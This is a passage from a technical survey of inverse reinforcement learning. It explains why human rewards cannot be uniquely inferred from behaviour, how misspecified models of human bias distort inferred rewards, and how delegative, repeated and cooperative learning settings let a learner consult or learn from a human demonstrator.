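An experimenter could mark the hiding places with sticks. If the jay then digs up all ten, its behavior would fit a jay that had forgotten two of them, but also one that likes digging beside sticks, or one that hates acorns and pursues the opposite of what it wants. Observing an optimal demonstrator in enough environments can remove much of the ambiguity about its reward. More observations can't remove the ambiguity between mistakes and aims, because every explanation in the table has a version that fits them too.

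Mindermann and Armstrong also use a result by Everitt and colleagues on how much a learner can lose if it can't exclude any reward. The value of a policy under $-R$ is minus its value under $R$, so for any policy $\pi$

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) + \text{Reg}(\pi, -R) = \max_{\pi'} V^{\pi'}(R) - \min_{\pi'} V^{\pi'}(R).$$

The right-hand side is the gap between the best and the worst policy for $R$, so one of the two regrets must be at least half that gap. If the ten acorns are either all worth 1 to the jay or all worth −1, a robot that digs up $k$ of them has a regret of $10 - k$ in the first case and $k$ in the second. The lowest regret it can guarantee not to exceed is 5, by digging up five acorns.

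None of this affects a robot that only copies the jay in the same environment, because it gets the same reward as the jay under all four explanations.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the truth

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits their data. Mindermann and Armstrong show that this preference doesn't rule out a jay that systematically pursues the opposite of its aims. As in Kosoy's measure of agency, let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $x$.

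Take the simplest pair $(p, R)$ that is compatible with $\pi$, and the shortest program that writes it out. Now add a few instructions: run $p$ on $R$ to get $\pi$, then write out the planner $p_\pi$ that always returns $\pi$, together with a reward of zero. The extra instructions have some fixed length $c$, so

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c.$$

An indifferent agent is therefore about as simple an explanation as any. The same argument applies to a rational agent whose reward is 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else, and to an agent that minimizes the negative of that reward.

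Suppose a planner $p$ with reward $R$ produces the demonstrator's policy $\pi$. Let $-p$ be the planner that flips the sign of its reward and then does what $p$ would do. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so the reversed pair $(-p, -R)$ also fits. Reversing a pair takes only a few extra instructions, and reversing it again restores the original, so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most a constant $c$. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether a jay wants acorns or hates them.

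The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language could be designed so that the single character "0" stands for the true planner and reward. The theorems assume a language in which the extra instructions are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Even a small $c$ can matter if the learner halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, since ten bits then change the odds by a factor of about a thousand. But the language determines which explanation becomes more likely, and the demonstrator has no influence over the language.

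Mindermann and Armstrong go further and conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a reasonable account of a person has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already contains those facts, but it doesn't determine how to divide them between bias and taste, and people disagree about that. In studies of the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about choices between gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. So an account of someone's biases also contains information about the person who wrote it.

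If the conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong explanations, and even if the conjecture is wrong, that preference can favour the right one by at most about $c$ bits.

### What the observer has to add

The learner therefore needs assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions, and observation can't supply them. People evidently have some, because they constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgements often agree.

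One such assumption is that agents are fairly good at getting what they want. Kosoy's measure of agency includes it. Under this measure, the explanation that a jay hates acorns scores badly, because such a jay would do better with the very simple policy of sitting still all winter.

In her discussion with Christiano about the committee, Kosoy also sketched a model of a demonstrator with limited time to reason. The demonstrator acts optimally given its beliefs, but it treats some impossible outcomes as possible because it hasn't thought them through. The learner uses the same cone as before to find a utility function over all the outcomes the demonstrator considers possible, then keeps only the part that covers outcomes that can actually happen.

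Kosoy's example is someone who is ill and wants whichever pill works. They start out 90% sure that the homeopathic pill is better than the conventional one, then learn that a controlled trial favoured conventional medicine. If they have no time to think, they don't connect the trial with their choice and take the homeopathic pill. If they have time, they realise that the trial reflects the facts and take the conventional one. If they are in a hurry nine times in ten, someone who just counted which pills they took would conclude that they like homeopathy. Kosoy's learner infers that they want the pill that works, because a liking for homeopathic pills wouldn't disappear when they had time to think.

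The same choices also fit a person who wants the pill that *doesn't* work. This person is at first 90% sure that the homeopathic pill is useless, so they take it when they are in a hurry. Given time to think, they conclude that trials favor the wrong pill, so they take the conventional one. Kosoy's model excludes this person because it assumes that deliberation leads to true conclusions. That is also a normative assumption, though a much more plausible one than most. She acknowledged that a learner that infers beliefs and utilities together might overfit, and that she had no impeccable argument that it wouldn't. She expected the right formalism to avoid this, since outside observers find it natural to attribute values to people without ever watching anyone deliberate for very long.

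Christiano was still not convinced that a working version of the idea exists. Besides his doubts about simulating realistic people for the learner to practise on, he thought practising on simpler agents relied on strong assumptions about transfer to humans. A successful learner would also use information from the surrounding world to understand people, and the practice cases wouldn't contain that information. Kosoy replied that one could generate whole environments along with agents adapted to them, but neither of them had experimental evidence for their view.

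### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested on a small scale whether a learner can work out a demonstrator's biases for itself. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A learner that attributes this to a preference for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so the student can enjoy writing it again.

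The simulated demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids with rewards in seven cells. Some demonstrators were optimal. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, took long detours to avoid temptation, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type also had a noisy version. The learner used a neural network as its planner and received 8,000 demonstrations, each in a different grid. It relied on the demonstrator planning the same way every time.

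That isn't enough by itself, because a planner that minimises $-R$ also behaves the same way in every grid. So the researchers tried two normative assumptions. In the first version, the learner was given the true rewards for 7,000 of the grids. In the second, it was given no rewards, but it started from a planner trained to be optimal and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. They scored each method by the share of the possible reward that an optimal planner would collect using the inferred rewards.

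| Method | Share of possible reward, averaged over demonstrators | Correct predictions of an optimal demonstrator's moves in new grids |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 67% | 61% |
| Assume it is Boltzmann-rational | 80% | 60% |
| Learn the planner from grids with known rewards | 90% | 62% |
| Start from an optimal planner, then learn planner and rewards | 86% | 64% |
| Learn planner and rewards from scratch | 3% | 72% |

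The method with no normative assumption made the best predictions but obtained almost no reward. Christiano's argument would lead us to expect this, since a learner that is free to choose both the planner and the reward can predict well without recovering the demonstrator's reward.

Learning the demonstrator's biases helped, but approximating the planner with a neural network lost about as much as the learning gained. When the demonstrator was optimal, rewards inferred with an exact model of it earned 98% of the possible reward, compared with 87% for those inferred with a neural planner trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues expected better planners to reduce this loss, but the method would still need either known rewards or a starting assumption that the demonstrator is optimal.

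Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulated people and exact calculation to study how much a learner could gain from knowing a person's bias. They introduced biases by changing one part at a time of the equation that defines optimal values, so that a person might, for example, be optimistic about chance events or look only a few steps ahead. A learner that treated these people as Boltzmann-rational could end up with less accurate beliefs about the reward than if it had ignored their behaviour. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because they can't see a larger one further away, and the learner concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one.

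Modeling the right kind of bias often helped even when its assumed strength was wrong. In many cases, a learner that modeled people as short-sighted, but to the wrong degree, still did much better than one that modeled them as noisily rational.

Some biases even made people's actions more informative than perfectly rational actions would have been. On one grid with a hole near two rewards, a rational person steps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. The learner can therefore infer from the optimist's move which reward is larger. But this inference requires the learner to model the person as an optimist, and in these experiments the researchers gave it that information.

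### Wrong about what people know and plan

A learner's model of how real people behave will be wrong somewhere. In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Steinhardt and Evans give ordinary examples. If someone walks to a café that has closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed infers that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, the learner infers that they like resetting them. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong bottle, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

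In one worked example, Alice has nine days to write a paper, and the learner has to infer how much she values having it done. Writing it carries a penalty of 1, and each day of delay adds a small further penalty, so a rational Alice would write it on the first day or not at all. Alice actually waits until the last day. A learner that assumes she is optimal apart from some noise is very confident by the sixth day that the paper isn't worth the effort to her. An assistant that acted on this might clear the paper from her calendar. When she finally writes it, the learner infers that her behaviour was mostly noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it started. A learner that allows for procrastination never becomes confident that she doesn't care about the paper.

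Longer plans make such errors harder to detect. If someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on the hundredth, a model in which they love boring tasks predicts their actions correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that has the right goal but mistimes two days is correct on only 98, so a learner that picks the more accurate model will choose the wrong reward. The error shows up when a shortcut to the goal appears, because the person takes it, while an assistant with the wrong reward would have found them more boring tasks.

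In those cases, the wrong model eventually makes a bad prediction. Steinhardt and Evans's last example is a smoker, Bob, who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. Here, though, the theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour across a wide range of imagined situations. They still think an assistant shouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments, because people who know about addiction wouldn't conclude that he values smoking. One suggestion is to give more weight to choices people make after careful reflection, but Steinhardt and Evans say this is still hard to turn into an algorithm that works safely.

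### Errors that leave the best policy intact

Some errors in the behavioural model don't harm the resulting policy, and Skalse and Abate (2023) work out which ones in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume the learner has unlimited data and finds a reward that fits the data perfectly under the wrong model. They then ask whether this reward has exactly the same best policies as the true reward, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

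| What the learner assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrator | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | Any, if the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong $\alpha$, and some others with no simple description | A wrong $\alpha$ |

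Suppose our bee's model has $\beta = 0.5$, but the bee flies to the lime tree only 60% of the time instead of 80%. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that the clover is worth 8.2, when it is worth 6. The learner still rates the lime tree higher, so it flies to the right place despite the error. If the wind then strengthens as before, so that only three flights in ten get through, the error sends the learner to the clover when the lime tree is still better.

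The tolerance in the first column is less useful than it looks. If the demonstrator takes the best action most often in every state, the learner could find the best policy without inferring a reward, by copying the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state. Many human biases also violate this condition, as with Alice, who makes the wrong choice on eight days out of nine.

If the learner has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities, none of the three models guarantees that the inferred reward will even lead to the right optimal policy. Skalse and Abate later proved that even mild errors of this kind can badly distort the inferred reward.

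### People who change their minds

Standard models also assume that people discount future rewards at a constant rate, which many behavioural studies contradict. People seem closer to hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $1/(1 + kt)$. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that such discounting limits what a learner can infer about the reward, even if the learner's behavioural model is exactly right.

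They give the example of someone with $k = 1$ who is thinking of joining a gym. Membership costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefits afterwards are worth 30. Before joining, the plan to join and exercise is worth

$$-1 - \tfrac{16}{2} + \tfrac{30}{3} = 1,$$

so it beats staying at home. But once they have joined, exercising is worth $-16 + \tfrac{30}{2} = -1$, and they would rather go home. A "naive" person doesn't foresee this, so they join and then go home. A "sophisticated" person does foresee it and never joins. A "resolute" person sticks to the original plan and exercises. Even if we knew the reward exactly, we would still have to decide whose judgement counts, that of the person at the door or that of the person facing the treadmill, before we could say that going home was a mistake.

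In practice we don't know the reward either. Suppose a naive person chooses by softmax with $\beta = 1$. They join 73% of the time and, once they have joined, exercise 27% of the time. Someone else who gets 1 from the pleasure of joining, loses 1 by exercising and gets nothing afterwards would join and exercise at the same rates. A learner meant to help by planning with a constant discount factor of 0.9 should get the first person to exercise and let the second join without exercising. But it can't work out from any record of their visits which person it is dealing with.

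Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every task with a time limit, the demonstrator's behaviour fits both the true reward and some other reward with different best policies. This holds for any true reward, unless the demonstrator discounts the first step by exactly the factor $\gamma$ that the learner plans with. The ambiguity doesn't matter to a learner that only predicts or copies the demonstrator, because both rewards lead to the same behaviour, but it is a problem for one that tries to correct the demonstrator's impatience.

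### When small errors stay small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one result against and one in favour of the idea that a nearly correct behavioural model leads to a nearly correct reward. They describe the reward by parameters $\theta$, assume that the data would uniquely identify the true parameters $\theta^*$ if the behavioural model were right, and measure the model's error by KL divergence.

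When actions are continuous, a model of the person can be as close to the truth as we like while the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible. In an example based on theirs, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ determines whether high or low numbers earn more reward. The learner sees a pick of 0.9 and infers a high $\theta$. But if $\theta$ is below 0.001, the person is a billion times more likely than the learner thinks to pick a number in a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is a trillionth wide, this quirk affects about one pick in a thousand, and the divergence is only about 0.02. Yet someone who knew about the quirk would infer from the same pick that $\theta$ is close to zero.

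Real people are unlikely to have quirks at exactly the points where the learner happens to observe them. Hong and colleagues therefore add the assumption that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of $\theta$, with curvature at least $c$. Roughly, this means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, a higher reward for chocolate never makes them switch to vanilla. Then the estimate $\tilde\theta$ satisfies

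$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[\text{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the person's actual behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ is what the learner's model predicts for the true reward. The idea of the proof is that under the learner's model, the true reward falls short of a perfect fit by exactly this divergence. No other reward can fit better than perfectly, so the learner gains at most that much by choosing a wrong one, and the curvature limits how far away such a reward can be.

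For particular biases, they also bound the divergence, but these bounds can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the person's is 0.89, the bound is 7.3. A model with that divergence would typically give the person's actions probabilities about 1,400 times too low.

Simulations gave much better results. Hong and colleagues tried demonstrators who were short-sighted, misunderstood their environment or were still learning, and each time small errors in the model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad, and the learner had to infer the pad's position. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's estimate improved as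 its model moved from near-optimal play towards the way these people played. However, the researchers produced the better models by mixing in a policy trained on the players' own games, which a modeller who starts from psychology would not have.

This result is consistent with Shah and colleagues' finding that the best predictor earned almost nothing, because the bound measures a model's accuracy differently. It compares what people do with what the model predicts they would do *given their true reward*. A planner that pursues the opposite of its reward can predict the jay's behavior perfectly if the inferred reward is also reversed. But given the jay's true reward, it predicts that the jay will eat nothing, so its error by this measure is huge. We would already need to know some true rewards to find out whether a model is good in this sense.

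### A wrong reward and a bad policy

Hong and colleagues measure only the error in the inferred reward, because the effect of that error on behaviour depends on the environment. In some environments, a tiny difference between two rewards can cause a large loss, so they couldn't bound the loss without knowing the environment.

Chan and colleagues measured both kinds of harm in a driving simulator. The driver had to merge into traffic, had one of four possible rewards, and planned a fixed number of steps ahead. The learner knew that number. The figures for information come from a Bayesian learner, and the rest come from a faster, approximate method. A similarity of 1 means that the inferred reward gives everything the right relative weight.

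| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information about the reward, out of 2 bits | Similarity of inferred reward to true reward | Normalised return from acting on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The reward inferred from the driver who planned three steps ahead was almost perfect, yet acting on it gave a lower return than acting on the slightly less accurate reward inferred from the driver who planned five. With seven steps, the inferred reward was far from the true one, but the learner still achieved a return of 0.856. The seven-step driver merged in much the same way under all four rewards, so its driving was almost no evidence of which reward it had. This similarity is probably also why a learner with the wrong reward could still merge fairly well. On a road where the four rewards require different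 manoeuvres, the same mistake could lower the return much more.

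## What is gained if the learner acts alongside the demonstrator?

A learner that misjudges what a driver wants may discover its mistake on the next road if the driver is still there to object. The learners discussed so far watched first and acted later, and their main difficulty was that several rewards, or several mixtures of aims and mistakes, fit the same behaviour. Kosoy has shown that watching is also limited because a record of behaviour can contain the answer but be useless if extracting it would take too long. A learner that takes part in the task can sometimes avoid this problem.

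### A bit that no observer can read

In Kosoy's example, the demonstrator's reward depends on a single hidden bit. The demonstrator knows the bit and acts as well as it can. The learner watches for many episodes and then has to take over.

Public-key encryption hides the bit. Anyone can scramble a message with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can unscramble it in a reasonable time. The messages here are strings of bits, and the environment can pair a message with a "question", another string of the same length. The answer is 1 if the number of places where both strings have a 1 is odd, and 0 otherwise. For example, the message 1101 and the question 0111 both have a 1 in two places, so the answer is 0.

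An episode goes like this:

1. The environment makes two pairs of keys and publishes the two public keys.
2. The demonstrator makes up two random messages, scrambles one with each key and publishes the results.
3. The environment unscrambles both messages and secretly tosses a coin. On heads, it publishes a question for each message such that the two answers differ. On tails, it publishes questions whose answers are both the opposite of the hidden bit.
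4. The demonstrator reveals one of its messages. It gets two points if the answer for that message equals the hidden bit, and one point if not.

The demonstrator knows both messages, so on heads it reveals the one whose answer matches the bit. On tails neither matches, so the demonstrator reveals one at random. An observer therefore sees the bit on heads and its opposite on tails. Because the observer doesn't know how the coin fell, it is equally likely to see either value, whatever the bit is.

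The other message would reveal the bit. If the two answers differ, the coin came up heads and the bit is the visible answer. If they agree, the bit is the opposite of the visible answer. The message stays encrypted, but an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it and learn the bit from one episode. If the encryption is secure, an observer whose computing time is at most polynomial in the key length learns nothing useful, however many episodes it has time to watch.

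Kosoy's full version also has an adversary that gains whatever the demonstrator loses. In each episode, the adversary secretly bets on a pattern in the scrambled messages and on which message the demonstrator will reveal. The demonstrator loses a point if the first bet succeeds, and another if the second succeeds in an episode where the revealed answer doesn't match the bit. The demonstrator's only defence is to be unpredictable, so it has essentially one best way to play, which earns 0.75 points per episode on average. A learner that takes over for an episode and has to guess the bit earns 0.375, and watching the demonstrator for all the time it has doesn't noticeably improve that.

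### Is the example too hostile?

One reader objected that it is no surprise a hostile environment can stop you learning. Kosoy replied that this isn't obvious, since some learning algorithms cope with hostile environments by randomising. The adversary is there to stop the demonstrator from signalling, not to hide the bit. Without it, a demonstrator that wanted to help could reveal its first message on every tails if the bit is 1, and its second if the bit is 0.

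Another reader argued that problems that are hard in theory are rarely hard in practice unless someone has made them hard on purpose, for example by encrypting a message. Kosoy disagreed, citing a result by Impagliazzo and Levin that if cryptography is possible, some problems are hard even on almost uniformly random cases. She also thought approximate answers might not be enough, because small errors in what an AI believes people value could be catastrophic. She asked for a definition of a natural class of environments that excludes examples like hers but still allows other agents as complex as the learner, and nobody in the discussion offered one.

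The example proves that no efficient method of learning by watching works in every environment, but it doesn't show how much of people's ordinary behaviour hides their aims in this way. Kosoy's intuition was that a learner in a typical complex environment could extract some of the important information but not all of it.

### Taking over unannounced

If the learner plays an episode itself, it makes up both messages and so knows both answers. The first time the coin comes up tails, the two answers agree, and the learner knows that the bit is the opposite of that shared answer.

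The environment can prevent this by always choosing heads when the learner is playing. Kosoy's result therefore still holds if the learner and the demonstrator take turns, as long as the environment's choice can depend on whose turn it is. If it can't, about half of the learner's episodes will reveal the bit.

Kosoy proposed a more general version of this idea, in which the learner switches at random between four ways of running an episode. It can act as the demonstrator would if the bit were 0, act as the demonstrator would if the bit were 1, let the demonstrator act, or do what looks best on current evidence. Because the environment's response can't depend on the hidden random choice, the learner can compare the results to find out which imitation resembles the real demonstrator. In the fourth kind of episode, it may do better than the demonstrator. Her example was a Twitter account that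 either a person or an AI could be running. She acknowledged that the environment can't be completely isolated from the switch in reality, but hoped that approximate isolation would be enough.

### Handing over the difficult decisions

Kosoy then developed a setting called delegative inverse reinforcement learning. At every step, the learner either acts or lets an "advisor", the demonstrator, act and watches what the advisor does. Only the advisor sees the rewards. The learner doesn't know how the environment works either, so it has to find out what is safe as well as what is good.

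The learner can't do this by trial and error. Suppose a machine has one button that gives a point at every press and another that breaks the machine for good. A learner that can't tell them apart has to press one to find out, and that press may break the machine. Most guarantees in reinforcement learning assume that no mistake is final, or that the learner gets a fresh start after each episode.

The advisor does know the environment and the reward, and it makes mistakes of a limited kind. Let $t$ be the time scale of the discounting, so that a reward $n$ steps away shrinks by $e^{-n/t}$, and scale all values to lie between 0 and 1. In any situation, the advisor's probability of taking action $a$ must satisfy

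$$\pi(a) \ \le\ e^{\beta\,(Q(a) - V)}\ \max_{a'} \pi(a'),$$

where $Q(a)$ is the value of the action and $V$ is the value of the best one. A Boltzmann-rational advisor meets this condition. The advisor's most likely action must be a best one, and ruinous actions must be extremely unlikely.

Kosoy proved that if $\beta$ grows faster than $t^{2/3}$ and one of the learner's hypotheses is true, the learner's value approaches the best possible as $t$ grows. In her proof, the learner acts for itself when it expects to lose very little, and otherwise delegates to the advisor. It delegates about $t^{2/3}$ times and loses about $1/\beta$ each time because the advisor isn't perfect, so the total loss vanishes only if $\beta$ grows faster than $t^{2/3}$. Kosoy (2017) restates the guarantee in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* as a total regret of order $n^{2/3}$ over $n$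 steps.

Suppose we add a third button that does nothing, and let $t$ be a million and $\beta$ be 100,000. Pressing the idle button wastes only about a millionth of the total value, so a softmax advisor presses the paying button 52.5% of the time and the idle one 47.5%, and breaks the machine with probability $e^{-100{,}000}$. A learner that always delegates gets about half of the possible reward, while one that delegates 5,000 times and then keeps pressing the button the advisor pressed most often gets more than 99%.

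So the learner can do much better than the advisor it learned from. It doesn't need to know what any button is worth, but the advisor's most frequent choice does have to be the best one. With people it often isn't, as we saw with Alice and her unwritten paper.

Kosoy extended the theorem to two more cases. In the first, the advisor has only beliefs about the environment, and the learner comes to do as well as anyone could by those beliefs. In the second, the advisor may become "corrupt", for instance because the learner has manipulated it or someone has tampered with its messages. The theorem covers this case if corruption can be avoided without much loss and the advisor avoids it as if the worst possible policy would follow. Kosoy thought this condition much too strong for real people.

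### An advisor who only knows what is safe

In the 2017 variant, the advisor only has to be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-run value and takes a nearly optimal action with at least some small probability $\epsilon$. Such an advisor might choose at random among the safe actions, and the learner then couldn't infer from its choices which of them are good. The learner therefore has to see the rewards itself. This is no longer inverse reinforcement learning, since the advisor teaches the learner only what is safe. The regret rises to order $n^{3/4}$, and the theorem covers only environments with finitely many states.

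*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an algorithm for a learner with a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. The learner picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and follows its best policy for a while before picking again. It takes an action itself only if the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis the learner still considers possible. Such an action is safe because a sane advisor never does anything ruinous. Otherwise, the learner delegates to the advisor and updates its beliefs based on what the advisor does. It also drops hypotheses that have become very improbable, at a small risk of dropping the true one.

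Over a million steps, the bounds are about 32,000 for regret and about 32 for the number of delegations. Both figures leave out factors that grow with the number of hypotheses and with $1/\epsilon$.

A real environment never repeats itself exactly, so a finite list of states is a serious restriction. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues removed it in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). Their learner asks a mentor when the current state is unlike any it knows, and they assume that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. They prove that both its regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps. The learner must also know in advance which class of policies includes the mentor's, because the assumption about similar states isn't enough by itself. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024)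 proves that even with that assumption, a learner that rarely asks can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case, although the mentor can always avoid disaster.

Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, whereas Kosoy's learner approaches the best possible reward even if its advisor is mediocre. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee also weakens quickly as states take more numbers to describe. With ten numbers, the bound on the average loss per step falls only as $T^{-1/22}$, where $T$ is the number of steps, so halving the bound takes about four million times as many steps.

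### Learning only from errors

Delegation suits tasks in which a single error can be fatal. If errors are tolerable, the learner can act and let the person correct it. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a learner that performs a series of tasks for one person. Each task has its own known reward $R$, and the person also has an unknown reward $\theta^*$ that applies to every task. When a robot parks a car, for example, $R$ might reward it for getting into the space, while $\theta^*$ covers preferences such as not boxing in the neighbours.

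The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the proposal falls short of the best policy for $\theta^* + R$ by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the person counts it as a mistake and demonstrates the best policy. Otherwise the person does nothing.

Suppose a farmer's robot decides each day whether to mow a patch of meadow where larks nest. The robot knows what the hay is worth that day, but it knows only that the larks' worth to the farmer lies between −1 and 1. The true figure is 0.3, and the farmer tolerates a loss of 0.05. The robot's estimate is always the middle of the range it still considers possible.

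| Value of the hay | Robot's guess for the larks | What the robot does | Loss | Range afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | Mows | 0.10, so the farmer corrects it | 0 to 1 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | Leaves the patch | 0.10, so the farmer corrects it | 0 to 0.50 |
| 0.28 | 0.25 | Mows | 0.02, which the farmer accepts | 0 to 0.50 |

After two corrections, the guess is within 0.05 of the true value, and the robot cannot lose more than the farmer tolerates, whatever the price of hay.

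With $d$ unknown numbers, the range becomes an ellipsoid, and the guess $c$ is its centre. Let $x^*$ and $x$ be the feature totals of the person's policy and the learner's. When the learner makes a mistake, the person's policy is better by more than $\varepsilon$ under $\theta^*$, but it was no better under $c$. Subtracting one comparison from the other gives

$$(\theta^* - c)\cdot(x^* - x) > \varepsilon.$$

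The truth therefore lies on one side of a plane through the centre. The learner discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains, which reduces the volume by a factor of at least $e^{1/(2(d+1))}$. No cut ever removes a reward within $\varepsilon/2$ of the truth, so the volume can't shrink forever, and the mistakes have to stop. Amin and colleagues show that there can be at most

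$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

of them, however many tasks there are and whoever picks them. With ten unknown numbers and a tolerance of 0.1, this is about 1,060 mistakes.

No algorithm can guarantee fewer than order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ mistakes. An opponent who picks the tasks can test one of the $d$ unknown numbers at a time, comparing it with the middle of the range the learner still thinks possible. The learner then errs about half the time, and each round of $d$ tasks only halves its uncertainty. If the learner picks the tasks instead, it can test all the numbers at once, and order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ demonstrations are enough.

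### Why few errors don't require the right reward

Suppose the hay is worth 0.9 every day. The robot initially guesses that the larks are worth 0, so it mows every day, which is what the farmer wants. Because it never makes a mistake, it never gets a demonstration and never learns whether the farmer likes larks, but it doesn't need to know this as long as the price of hay stays high.

In general, each mistake teaches the learner something about the reward, and the learner already does well enough on tasks that would teach it nothing. A gap in its knowledge can cause a mistake only when a task depends on the missing information, and the learner then gets a correction. Amin and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If no possible task could still make the learner err, its guess must be within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward. So a learner can err seldom on the tasks that come up without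 knowing the reward, but it has to know the reward if it must never err on any possible task.

The bound limits the number of mistakes, not the harm they do, so mowing over the last nest in the county counts as only one of the 1,060 mistakes allowed. The person must also be able to recognise a bad policy and demonstrate an optimal one. Amin and colleagues relax the second requirement a little in another version, where the person watches the robot act, stops it at the first clearly inferior action and demonstrates a single run from that point. The run starts there because one from the beginning might never reach the situation the robot got wrong. Single runs are noisy, so the learner waits for a batch of mistakes before it updates, and the bound grows to order $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

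Losses below the tolerance don't count as mistakes, but they can still add up. Later work therefore bounds the learner's total loss, in a setting where the learner sees the person's choice after every round. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026) gives an algorithm whose expected total loss is at most $2^{21}\sqrt d$, however long it runs. No algorithm can improve on the order of $\sqrt d$, but the constant is so large that with ten unknown numbers ($d = 10$), the bound is uninformative for about the first three million rounds. In *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, Woodruff (2026) notes that Sakaue's algorithm, which reaches this order, needs $(dT)^{O(d)}$ optimisations in every round, where $T$ is the number of rounds, and asks whether polynomial time is enough.

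### A demonstrator who teaches

The farmer who corrects the robot treats each demonstration as ordinary work. Someone who knows that a robot is learning from them might act differently. For example, when we show a friend how to make coffee in our kitchen, we point out where the spare filters are, even though we don't need one.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the human knows. The robot doesn't take on the human's tastes, so if it learns that someone wants coffee, it should bring them coffee rather than want some itself. The human teaches and the robot learns when doing so increases the shared reward, even though the rules of the game don't require either.

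In their example, the human first makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot watches, and then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. The robot initially considers every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so the human slightly prefers staples and, acting alone, would make two of them. A robot that expects this kind of demonstration concludes only that $\theta$ is below one half. Its average estimate is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples.

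| What the human makes | Human's items are worth | What the robot makes | Robot's items are worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Making two staples would earn the human the most reward on their own turn, but it is a poor way to teach the robot what they prefer, because someone who detests paperclips would do the same. By making a more informative choice, the human gives up 0.02 in reward on that turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's.

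The human should make one of each whenever this total of 51 exceeds what making two of the preferred item would lead to. If the human prefers staples, making two staples leads to a total of $92(1-\theta)$, which equals 51 at $\theta = 41/92$, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the human should make one of each when $\theta$ is between $41/92$ and $51/92$. An expert who ignores the robot would do so only at $\theta = 1/2$. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3, because most people in this example have a preference strong enough for the plain demonstration to convey.

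Teaching can matter much more when the reward has more features to convey. In the experiment, a simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the time, and the robot then acted alone from a random cell. The reward was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each centred on a known point of the grid, and the robot inferred the weights using maximum entropy IRL.

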